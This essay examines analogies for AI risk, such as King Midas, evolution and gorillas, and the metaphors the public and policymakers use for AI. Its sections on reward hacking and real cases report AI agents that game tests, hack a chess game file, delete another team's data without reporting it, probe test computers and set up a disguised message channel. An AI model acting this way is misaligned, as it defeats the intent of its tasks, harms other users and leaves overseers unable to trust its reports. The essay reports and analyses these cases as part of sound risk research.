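Most explanations of how advanced AI could go wrong rely on a few analogies, and each covers a different part of the argument. The story of King Midas is about asking for the wrong thing. The comparison with human evolution is about training that produces goals nobody chose, and the one with gorillas is about what happens to people once machines are more capable than humans. Writers had few real cases to check these comparisons against when they first used them, but researchers have since recorded AI agents breaking the rules of their tasks thousands of times.

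### Wishes that come true

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often uses the story to explain AI risk. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he wrote that "getting what one asks for is not always a good thing". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, quotes him calling a robot that brilliantly pursues the wrong objective "the old King Midas problem". The institute's own example is a household robot that cooks the cat because its owner asked for a high-protein dinner and there is no meat in the house.

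Russell's essay also quotes a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* compares machines that learn to the magic in several stories. In one, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and soon a factory pays him exactly that sum because its machinery has killed his son. Wiener also gives an example without magic, in which someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy.

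In these stories, the wish corresponds to the objective people give a machine, the magic to the machine's ability to achieve it, and the son's death to a consequence nobody thought to rule out. Hearers can infer that a machine might do terrible harm while doing exactly what someone asked, without malice or malfunction. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) jokes that people who get three wishes from a genie always use the third to undo the first two. He stresses that the machine doesn't need to become conscious or invent its own objectives to cause such harm.

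Wiener thought a bad objective was dangerous mainly when people couldn't step in quickly enough. He compared such people to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. Similarly, someone may have a working off switch but not know that it is time to use it. The apprentice's story includes this point, but the Midas story mostly lacks it. In Ovid's version, a god lets Midas wash the gift away in a river, and the apprentice is also rescued when his master comes home. Hearers could reasonably conclude that someone wiser will undo the damage, whereas a Future of Life Institute article on Russell's research emphasises the "potential irreversibility" of the mistake.

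Comparing AI to a genie is imprecise because it may make people worry either about careless wording or about an enemy, and those problems have quite different remedies. Wiener lists the genie from the *Arabian Nights* among his examples of literal-minded magic, but in his telling, a fisherman lets the genie out of a bottle and finds that it has vowed to kill him, which makes it hostile rather than literal-minded. In a 1949 article that Vice quotes, Wiener had already warned that we have no reason to expect such genies "to be well disposed to us".

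Even the literal-minded genie is a misleading analogy in one serious way. The stories put the mistake in the wording of the wish, so hearers may think that more careful wording would solve the problem. But developers don't write a language model's goals into it, and what it learns to pursue in training may differ from what any user asks for. The robot that cooks the cat also doesn't know that people love their pets. That picture of AI was natural when 80,000 Hours introduced an interview with Russell by saying that AI "lacks common sense", but today's chatbots can easily explain what is wrong with cooking the cat.

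### What happens when people word the wish carefully

Researchers call the behaviour closest to the Midas story reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told OpenAI's model o3 to win at chess against a program far too strong for it. In 88% of its games, o3 hacked the game's software to get a result that counted as a win, for instance by editing the file that stored the positions of the pieces. It never won a game fairly.

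Explicit rules can reduce this but don't always stop it, which suggests that wording isn't the whole problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% when the prompt contained no warning to 8.5% when it listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Better wording therefore helped a great deal, as the stories suggest. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more after a warning.

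The genie analogy may still fit some of the remaining cheating, because the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test, as if the agents were looking for a loophole. But the warnings also told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and an agent that ignores that instruction isn't taking its instructions too literally.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found even clearer exceptions in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tests, where cheating meant going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules prohibited. In some cases a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took that action. When AISI asked afterwards, models described their actions as wrong less than half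 the time, though AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules.

These cases suggest that something besides the request steers the agent. This influence most likely comes from training, and AISI thinks training techniques substantially affect cheating. An agent that learns to pass automatic checks by any available means will score well. The comparison with evolution is meant to explain how training could produce such an influence.

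### Evolution and contraception

Eliezer Yudkowsky was already using the comparison in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he imagines creatures that care only about spreading their genes. They wouldn't bother with sex that involved birth control, and they would give up sweets as soon as sweets got in the way of having descendants. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced people who enjoy sex and sugar for their own sake, and who use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue that developers won't get the goals they train for.

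| Evolution | AI training | What critics dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The procedure that adjusts the network's numbers | Selection changes genes, while the procedure changes the network itself |
| Spreading one's genes | Getting high scores | Selection had no fixed target, while developers choose what to score |
| Desires, such as for sex and sugar | Whatever the trained system pursues | People form many of their desires by learning during their lives |
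| The world of our distant ancestors | The training tasks | Nobody alive today grew up there |
| The modern world | Situations the system meets after its release | People today grew up in the modern world, so it trained them |
| Contraception | A way to get what the system pursues without what the developers wanted | People limited the size of their families long before modern contraception |

The most thorough critic of the evolution analogy is the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. His main point is that human beings are the product of two processes, one inside the other. Evolution shapes genes, which build a brain with some basic rewards, and the brain then learns for a lifetime without evolution correcting it. AI developers instead use a procedure that directly adjusts the network that does the thinking, at every step of training.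 Pope therefore thinks that AI training is much more like a person's learning during life than like evolution.

Pope also disputes the usual argument from contraception, which treats humanity as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another, where it began to behave differently. He argues that people today are a new training run, because their brains learned from the world they grew up in, which already had clinics and pharmacies.

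The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly jump and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who predict this note that human abilities grew enormously in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Pope attributes that growth to culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it does so about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, but most animals' learning is lost when they die. Humans began to pass some of theirs on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, he estimates, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers have no comparable store of wasted learning to draw on, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large network.

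Other critics question whether evolution failed at all. Selection favoured particular traits rather than "fitness" in general, and which traits it favoured depended on the surroundings. Dark moths, for example, did better in English cities when soot blackened them, until the air was cleaned and pale moths did better again. In humans, selection favoured the desire to have sex, have children and care for them, and most people still have these desires. On this view, evolution produced roughly the traits that were selected for, and a developer who selects steadily for good behaviour might get it too.

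That is a good objection to the usual version of the story, but it doesn't remove the worry. Developers can select for good behaviour only indirectly, by selecting for behaviour that their graders and automatic checks score highly, and that behaviour might not be good.

| What people infer about AI | Does it survive the objections? |
|---|---|
| Selecting for one result can produce a system that pursues another | Yes, as a possibility. One case is enough to show that selection doesn't guarantee a matching goal. |
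| A system can understand what its makers wanted without pursuing it | Yes, as a possibility. Biologists know what selection favoured and still use contraception. But evolution never tried to teach anyone to share its "aims", and developers do try. |
| Training will usually produce goals that nobody wanted | No. Evolution is a single case of a different process, and critics dispute even that case. |
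| Good behaviour in training will break down in new situations | No. It may be true, but people who grew up with contraception aren't an example of it. |
| Abilities will leap suddenly, as human abilities did | No. Culture explains the human leap. Pope accepts that AI could still improve very fast by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research. |

Pope goes further and says that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. That seems too strong, because explaining one episode in human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant to every other question, and the same standard would rule out most historical comparisons. His account of animals is also slightly oversimplified, since some birds learn their songs from older birds and some apes learn to use tools from other apes.

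The inferences that still hold are the ones that agents' behaviour now directly supports. Agents that pass a check without doing the task fit the first row of the table, and a model that considers whether something is cheating and then does it fits the second. The third row looks weaker than before. The security company Gray Swan ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Evolution produced one human species, so it can't show how much the outcome varies with the method, but these figures suggest that it varies a lot.

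The evolution analogy is about desires that people pursue all their lives, in many different ways. None of these tests shows an AI with a goal like that. An agent that edits a chess file may have learned a habit of cheating that appears only in tasks with a score.

### The gorilla and the clever slave

Russell's comparison with gorillas is about why it would matter if an AI system ended up with a goal that people don't share. As You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell* summarises it, the ancestors of gorillas and humans separated about ten million years ago, one line became more intelligent, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Russell asks why people would do any better if they built something much more intelligent than themselves.

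In *If We Succeed*, Russell makes the same argument without the gorilla analogy. Intelligence gives people power over other species, so if people build machines more intelligent than themselves, they will have to keep power over those machines forever. He quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who told an audience in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

The gorilla analogy shows well that the stronger side can threaten the weaker without hating it. Loggers and farmers who clear a forest mostly want the land and have nothing against gorillas. But humans threaten gorillas because they want things that gorillas need, and an extremely capable system that didn't pursue things humans need wouldn't threaten us in this way. The analogy can't show whether AI systems will have such goals, so it depends on another argument, such as the one about training.

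Gorillas also had no part in creating humans. They could not test us, choose what we learned or decide not to make us. People can do all three with AI systems, at least for now, so the comparison is too gloomy if it suggests that nothing can be done.

Another weakness is that the story ranks gorillas, humans and machines on a single scale of intelligence. Russell himself calls such a scale "completely inapplicable" to AI, since a system can be brilliant at one thing and useless at another. Humans also don't dominate gorillas through individual intelligence alone, since a lone, unarmed person in a forest has no control over the gorillas there. If Pope is right about culture, most of the difference comes from knowledge and tools that people built up over many generations. That doesn't make AI safer, because a system trained on human writing starts with much of that knowledge, but it is a different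 argument from the gorilla story.

Wiener had imagined a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman. He thought such a slave must often have dominated his master instead of obeying him. This fits AI better than the gorilla comparison in one respect, because the Roman, unlike the gorillas, had chosen the arrangement and held all the formal power. He wanted a slave who was both intelligent enough to be useful and completely obedient, which Wiener thought impossible. The comparison fails because an enslaved person has a life of their own and every reason to resist, and hearers may assume the same of a machine. Many will also sympathise with the slave, as they should, and so take the machine's side.

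### Something grown, and something behind a mask

People say that developers "grow" AI systems, or that AI is "grown, not crafted" in Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase, to correct the assumption that somebody wrote the rules a chatbot follows. Most people assume this because they know that programmers write software. A gardener chooses the seed, the soil and the amount of water, but doesn't put the leaf together and may not know how it works. Likewise, developers choose the text, the practice tasks and the scores, and get a network that they can't fully explain. From this analogy, people can correctly infer that when an AI system goes wrong, there may be no faulty line of code to fix.

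The metaphor of AI systems being "grown" gives little idea of what is likely to go wrong. Plants don't hide things from gardeners, as an AI system might from its developers. A plant's genes are already in the seed, whereas a network starts with almost nothing and gets its abilities from training. The metaphor also leaves out selection, the part of the process that can favour a pleasing answer over a true one. An analogy with dog breeding includes selection. Growing also sounds natural and gentle, as if an AI system would develop by itself, although a company has to decide to train it and then to release it.

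The alien behind a mask is a much darker picture of the same process. A cartoon that spread online from late 2022 shows a shoggoth, a huge, shapeless, many-eyed monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, holding up a small smiling mask. The monster's body stands for the network after its first training on enormous amounts of text, and the mask stands for the later training that makes it answer like a polite assistant. Maas's survey of AI metaphors, *AI is Like…*, lists the shoggoth as a variety of the alien.

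The cartoon correctly conveys that a friendly manner is weak evidence about what produced it. Developers trained for that manner, and a system could learn it without becoming trustworthy in other ways. But viewers are also likely to infer, though the cartoon gives no reason to believe it, that the monster is the real AI, with its own plans, and that the politeness is only pretence. Later training adjusts the same numbers in the network rather than putting a separate layer over them. It could change the system deeply or only slightly, and researchers would have to study actual models to find out how deep the change goes. The monster's body also isn't very alien, because what it represents was learned from things people wrote.

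In Lovecraft's story, another species created the shoggoths as labourers, and the shoggoths eventually rebelled. That plot is closer to the argument about loss of control than anything in the cartoon, but most people who see the cartoon know only that there is a monster behind the mask.

### The child and the new employee

Some comparisons make AI sound less threatening. In 1950 Turing suggested that researchers could build something like a child's mind and educate it, instead of imitating an adult mind. People who think of AI as a child expect it to make mistakes, learn from correction and pick up values from those who raise it. The comparison correctly conveys that a system in training learns from examples nobody meant as lessons.

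The analogy with raising a child fails because a human child is born ready to form attachments, and most children come to care what other people feel without anyone designing a method for it. Parents also have the experience of earlier generations, and about eighteen years in which the child is weaker than they are. An AI system may have no such dispositions, and its abilities can grow between one version and the next. Parents expect to lose control of their children and usually count it a success, so someone who takes the analogy seriously might conclude that people should let AI systems go their own way, which assumes the point in dispute.

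People who use AI at work may find it more natural to compare it to a new employee. The blog post *AI, LLMs and an explosion of metaphors* lists "digital colleague" among the metaphors that highlight benefits, although the chatbot Claude sorted the list. But the comparison can also convey risk, because employers check references, limit what new staff can access and have a second person approve large payments. Even a manager who has never heard of reward hacking understands why employees shouldn't mark their own work.

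But those precautions work partly because employees are people. An employee who cheats risks losing their career and reputation, and perhaps going to prison. A manager can also assume that one dishonest accountant doesn't make the others dishonest, but copies of one AI model are likely to share its faults. Agents may also pick up new faults from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, a pattern managers would recognise in employees. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, whereas employees who see a colleague caught would normally take it as a warning.

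### Do real cases explain the risk better?

Explainers could now describe what AI agents have done instead of using myths and animals. Faisal reports a case from Gray Swan's tests in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. In another case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the computers that ran the test. The attempt failed because AISI had secured those computers properly.

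Cases like these have a great advantage over King Midas, because nobody can object that AI is nothing like the source of the comparison. Unlike a myth, they also let a speaker say how often this happens. The rate was under 1% for one model and above 60% for another, though some of the figures are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Gray Swan measured 4.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

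Accounts of real cases also use metaphor. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that "rogue" is an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides important issues. In one incident he describes, OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and created an account whose name looked the same as the administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. Even "cheating" suggests a person who knows the act is wrong, and AISI says it uses the word without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. An explainer can reduce the problem by describing what the agent did before labeling the behavior.

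Some cases also need a lot of explanation. Gray Swan's example involves a build cache, a type of shared storage that few people know about, but nearly everyone understands what is wrong with moving pieces illegally to win at chess. The chess case is probably the best replacement for King Midas, since it is just as short and it happened.

The other analogies are harder to replace, because nobody in these cases permanently lost control of an AI system and the harm was mostly small. The usual next step is to argue from small tasks to important ones, as Cawley (2026) does in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. That argument is also an analogy, and it isn't obviously sound, since many people who cheat at board games pay their taxes honestly.

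There is some evidence that cheating can spread beyond the task where it began. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But these experiments don't show what would happen if a system could do great harm and avoid correction.

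The record of cheating doesn't show a clear trend to extrapolate either. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives AISI's figures for two models, 12.6% of test runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Across all the models it tested, AISI found no clear sign that more capable ones tried to cheat more or less often. AISI argues that the danger could still grow, because a more capable model might do more damage each time it cheats and be harder to catch.

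The cases also don't explain why we should expect AI systems to resist being shut down or retrained. The agents got around restrictions to finish a task, and no one has shown that they were trying to avoid shutdown or retraining. A case of cheating can make the argument about resistance easier to follow, but someone still has to state that argument and give reasons to think future systems will have goals that lead them to resist.

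Counting cases may become less useful as systems improve. AISI treats its figures as a minimum because its monitor misses some attempts, and it expects current detection methods to work less well on more capable models. If that happens, a fall in known cases could mean either that developers had trained the behaviour away or that the systems had become better at hiding it.

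## Which metaphors do the public and policymakers use for AI, and what follows from them?

The King Midas and gorilla comparisons come mostly from people who have spent years thinking about AI risk. The public uses other comparisons, most of them friendlier. When Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for a metaphor for AI, the most common answers were a tool, a brain and a search engine.

### What Americans compare AI to

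Cheng and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 and collected about 12,000 metaphors in people's own words. They used software to group metaphors with similar meanings, then revised the groups by hand until they had 20. The table shows half of them.

| AI is like | Share of answers | What people said about it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | 10% | You get out what you put in, as with an engine or a calculator |
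| A brain | 10% | It thinks, but without distractions or emotions |
| A search engine | 9% | It finds the best answer so that you don't have to |
| An assistant | 8% | You can delegate tasks to it, though it makes mistakes |
| A robot | 8% | It tries to think, or it looks human, like the Terminator |
| A computer | 7% | It processes data |
| A genie | 4% | It can do good and bad things |
| A child | 4% | It learns from those around it |
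| An animal | 2% | You reward it for doing tricks, as you would a dog |
| A thief | 0.5% | It takes other people's work and their jobs |

Few answers suggested danger. One person called AI "a tame wolf", and another compared it to a dog that might suddenly bite. Arguments about AI risk commonly compare AI to a genie that grants a badly worded wish, but the people in the survey who mentioned genies mostly had in mind how much AI can do. A warning that AI is like a genie may therefore sound like praise to the public.

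Cheng and colleagues also scored how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. They scored warmth by converting each metaphor into numbers representing its meaning and measuring whether it was closer to a set of warm words or cold ones. Over the 12 months, human-like metaphors became 34% more common and the average warmth score rose by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine.

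The scoring makes obvious mistakes, such as rating "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. These errors may average out over thousands of answers, and the growing number of comparisons to teachers and friends supports the same conclusion without relying on the warmth score. *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* also contains some warm comparisons, including one from a pupil who compared AI to a friend "because it is always there for us".

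### Do people trust AI because they call it a friend?

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the metaphors people used for AI predicted their trust in it. Age, gender, race, the date of the survey and how often people used AI together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21%. For willingness to adopt AI, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more.

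People who use human-like metaphors for AI don't always trust it more. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men, especially robots and genies, but women trusted AI less. Non-white and older participants also gave more human-like metaphors, and they trusted AI more. Trust probably depends more on what people think the human-like thing would do than on how human it is.

These are correlations, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. People may call AI a friend because they already trust it. Participants also gave their metaphor before they answered the questions about trust, which may have influenced their answers. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) comes closer to testing a cause. In that study, 400 Americans played a trust game, in which players typically decide how much money to give a partner who may return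 some of it. They trusted AI partners less than human ones, especially when the researchers had made the partners seem cold. This suggests that warmth affects trust, but the researchers varied the partner, not the metaphor.

The metaphors also date from 2023 and 2024, when fewer people knew AI from experience. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Someone explaining AI can therefore expect many people to start from a product they know. But people who think of ChatGPT when they hear "AI" may still think of the Terminator when they hear that AI could escape human control, and the survey didn't cover that.

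### From crystal balls to fast food

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of public debates about science, collects metaphors for AI. Her 2024 list was full of crystal balls, oracles, digital assistants and Swiss army knives. In *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, she compares it with a list from 2025, which included a funhouse mirror, fast food and "theft-tech". She concludes that hype had given way to criticism, and that critics had become more specific. Calling AI "theft-tech" identifies a particular danger, while calling it a "double-edged sword" only means that it has dangers. By early 2026 she also noticed some more hopeful metaphors, such as "aeroplanes for the mind".

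The two lists aren't directly comparable, because the first came from public discussion and the second mostly from academic papers. Scholars may be more critical than marketers in any year. Nerlich acknowledges that the people making the metaphors had changed. Respondents to Cheng and colleagues' survey used increasingly warm metaphors until at least August 2024, so academics and the public may have been moving in opposite directions.

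In *Metaphors for AI*, her overview of recent studies, Nerlich also notes that no academic had analysed the metaphors in AI safety itself, such as "guardrails". She quotes Jack Stilgoe's response to a headline in which Anthropic's chief executive warned that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. Stilgoe asked whether we shouldn't "move to a different path". Guardrails keep a car on the road it is already on, so someone who asks for them has accepted the direction AI is taking.

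### Five points at which a metaphor could matter

The choice of metaphor may have larger consequences when a legislator or judge makes it. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, gives the most detailed account of how this could happen. It lists 55 analogies in five groups, describing what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (an animal, a slave), what people use it for (a weapon, a judge) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). Maas uses "analogy" loosely, since some entries, such as "software", are literal descriptions.

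Maas argues that metaphors can influence a technology at five stages.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Inventing the technology | The phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested in electric cars in the early 2000s |
| Studying its effects | Comparing software code with legal texts helped legal scholars study code |
| Deciding which problems need attention | Campaigners against landmines and blinding lasers succeeded by stressing the injuries, but campaigners against "killer robots" have had less success |
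| Making policy | Early debates about nanotechnology drew on asbestos and genetically modified organisms |
| Applying the law | American courts in the mid-2000s compared search engines to newspaper editorials |

A metaphor's effect is easiest to trace at the last stage, because courts often have to decide which existing category a new thing belongs to. A US law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what their users post. If courts treat a chatbot like a search engine, its developer may get some of that protection, but if they treat it as the author of its answers, the developer could be liable for false or unlawful ones.

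In copyright cases against the makers of image generators, artists have called the programs "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Some defenders instead compare the programs to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. A court can check the artists' factual claim that the programs store copies, and Maas reports the objection that they don't.

Nerlich quotes a similar example from Michiel Smit. If AI is like a brain, training it on books is like letting a child read them, so copyright holders can't object. If AI is like a camera, whoever uses it should own the copyright in what it produces. A company could use the brain metaphor to defend its training data and the camera metaphor when its customers want to own the results.

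### AI as a nuclear weapon

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement compares these dangers by importance, not by how they work. But people who think of AI as a kind of nuclear weapon can easily go further and propose treaties, limits on who may build it, and inspections. Maas lists the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, among the models people have suggested for governing AI.

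Nuclear inspection works partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can measure. Training the most capable AI systems needs huge numbers of advanced chips, so inspectors might be able to monitor those too. But a finished model is a computer file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. Methods for tracking uranium don't show how to deal with that copying.

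*Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, calls the analogy with nuclear war misleadingly simple. It warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The article instead compares AI to nuclear winter, the cold and famine that could follow a nuclear war as smoke blocked the sun. That comparison is better suited to explaining harm that builds up gradually, but less useful for explaining a sudden loss of control.

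Others object to AI rules inspired by nuclear weapons. Nerlich (2024) quotes a critic who thinks such rules wouldn't stop people building powerful AI, but would "protect tech companies from competition". Nuclear history gives some reason to worry about who writes the rules. *Strange Stability* (2026) discusses a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who describes Cold War experts advising the government and campaigning for arms control in public while working for weapons-makers in private. This history doesn't make treaties a bad idea.

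### AI as a race

In an arms race, each side builds more weapons because the other does. If countries or companies are in a race to build AI, going faster seems the obvious response, and safety rules look like a handicap. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. People who believe they are in a race act as if they are, and their rivals then have to respond.

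The race metaphor has other faults. A race has a finishing line and a visible leader, but Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* found that 33% of Americans surveyed in June 2026 weren't sure whether the United States or China was ahead. Maas points out that the answer depends partly on how someone defines AI. More seriously, the winner of a race gets a prize, whereas everyone could lose if the leading developer built a system it couldn't control.

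But competition between AI developers is real, and a developer that slows down alone may well fall behind. Rivals in an arms race can also agree to limits instead of racing faster, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed treaties on nuclear weapons.

In 2026 the heads of two large companies used a metaphor from running to argue about AI. In August Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of most of the chips used to train AI, said that AI developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to set a pace. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang then put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Stan (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* that by October Huang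 was challenging Amodei's warnings in front of officials and leading a push to rename AI "super intelligence".

Both men could use the word "pace" because it commits a speaker to little. Runners pace themselves to finish sooner, so the word doesn't imply that anyone should stop or that the race is a mistake. Runners also set their pace by how they feel, which fits Huang's advice that developers should slow down if they feel out of control. A speed limit would be a better comparison for someone who wants a rule that applies to everyone, whether or not they feel in control.

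### AI as a tool or a normal technology

Calling AI a tool suggests that it should be treated like other products, with safety standards and compensation for people it injures. An advantage of this metaphor is that it keeps people responsible. *Metaphors for AI* describes a 2025 paper on radiology by Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch, who argue that calling AI an "ally" or "friend" lets responsibility shift away from the radiologist, while calling it a tool does not.

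Maas warns that product rules can miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. Such rules also deal poorly with harms to people's rights that don't look like consumer injuries. The cheating that AISI recorded happened in tests, so rules that applied only to products on sale might not have covered it.

In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor presented a more careful version of this view, arguing that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet. They don't consider it trivial, but they expect its effects to take decades because organisations are slow to change how they work, which would give governments time to adapt. They recommend making society more resilient, so that it can better withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, and they oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few developers.

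The evidence on speed is mixed. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of American adults still didn't use chatbots in February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, though reaching the other half in that time is fast for a new technology. Chatbot use is also a poor measure of how quickly AI's abilities are growing, or how soon companies will let AI agents act on their own.

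The comparison with electricity is weakest on recovery from accidents. Societies made electricity safer by learning from fires and electrocutions, after which people could still wire the next building more safely. That method would fail if an AI accident left people unable to correct the system that caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI by ordinary means. They may be right, but they need evidence about AI itself, because an AI system might try to evade inspection, a problem that electrical wiring never posed.

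### AI as a person

"Agent" can mean something that acts, or someone who acts for another person, as an estate agent does. The second meaning raises the familiar problem that an agent may serve its own interests instead of its client's. The usual remedies are to monitor agents and give them better incentives. Monitoring makes sense for AI too, but a penalty that works on an estate agent may have no effect on a computer program.

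People who think of AI as a person may ask whether it should have duties or rights. Maas separates moral and practical reasons for giving it legal standing. The moral reason is that an AI system might have interests that deserve protection. The practical reason draws on company law, which lets companies own property and appear in court without assuming that they can feel pain. An AI system with similar standing might be easier to sue, but its developer could also use that standing to avoid blame.

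Maas reports that lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and that each comparison has different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. For example, an army is responsible for testing a weapon before using it, while a soldier is also responsible for refusing an illegal order.

Comparing AI to a person can also make the resources it uses look reasonable. *The Metaphor is the Message* criticises Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for comparing the resources needed to train an AI model with those needed to raise a child. Altman gave no figures, and the essay argues that even if the resources were equal, the child and the model wouldn't be equally valuable. Most parents don't raise a child to get a certain amount of work out of it.

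### Did any of these metaphors cause a policy?

The evidence that metaphors cause policies is fairly weak. Most of Maas's examples show that a metaphor and a policy occurred together, and in several, something else could explain both. In the early 1950s, for instance, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with" rather than "thinking machines". Soviet research then diverged from American research. But the campaign was part of a wider hostility to American ideas, which might have held the field back whatever metaphor its scientists had used.

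The example of "cyberspace" has a similar problem. The American military described the internet as another place to fight, like land, sea, air and space, and later set up Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* says that, in Maas's view, this language helped justify the new command. That is plausible, but other countries were also breaking into American computers, which would have been a good reason to create the command whatever it was called.

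The 2011 experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus, which Maas also cites, probably overestimated the metaphors' effect. Its participants were members of the public, whereas officials have to consider advisers, budgets and lobbyists, and often have more time.

Some striking metaphors have produced little policy. Nuclear comparisons have been common since at least 2023, but no international agency inspects AI developers as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Legislators can also pass extensive laws without a striking metaphor. The European Union's AI Act is one of the most extensive AI laws, yet *Metaphors for AI* mentions research on it that found mostly bland metaphors, such as a journey or a tool.

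Court rulings are better evidence, because judges publish their reasons and sometimes rely openly on a comparison. But a judge may decide a case on other grounds and choose the comparison afterwards. Courts can also avoid choosing a comparison at all. In 2023 the US Supreme Court heard two cases that could have settled how Section 230 applies to algorithms that recommend content, and it decided both without answering the question.

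Public speeches alone don't show whether the nuclear comparison persuaded an official to support an AI treaty or whether the official already wanted one and found the comparison useful. Private records can help show which came first, but few are available yet for AI. Historians of foreign policy have more of them. In 1965, for instance, American officials argued about Vietnam by comparing it to the Korean War and to Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938. Many of the officials' private memos are now public, so historians can check whether a comparison came up before a decision or only in its defence.

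## What have tests of different ways of describing AI found?

Researchers can test how wording affects the public's views of AI by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of it and comparing their answers. Most of these experiments have measured attitudes to AI or beliefs about it, so they show little about whether an analogy helps people understand how humans might lose control of AI.

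### The same articles in two wordings

Critics of AI coverage often object to sentences such as "the model thinks about the problem", arguing that human-like wording makes AI seem more capable than it is, so that people trust it or fear it too much. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim. They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix, and wrote two versions of each article with the same information.

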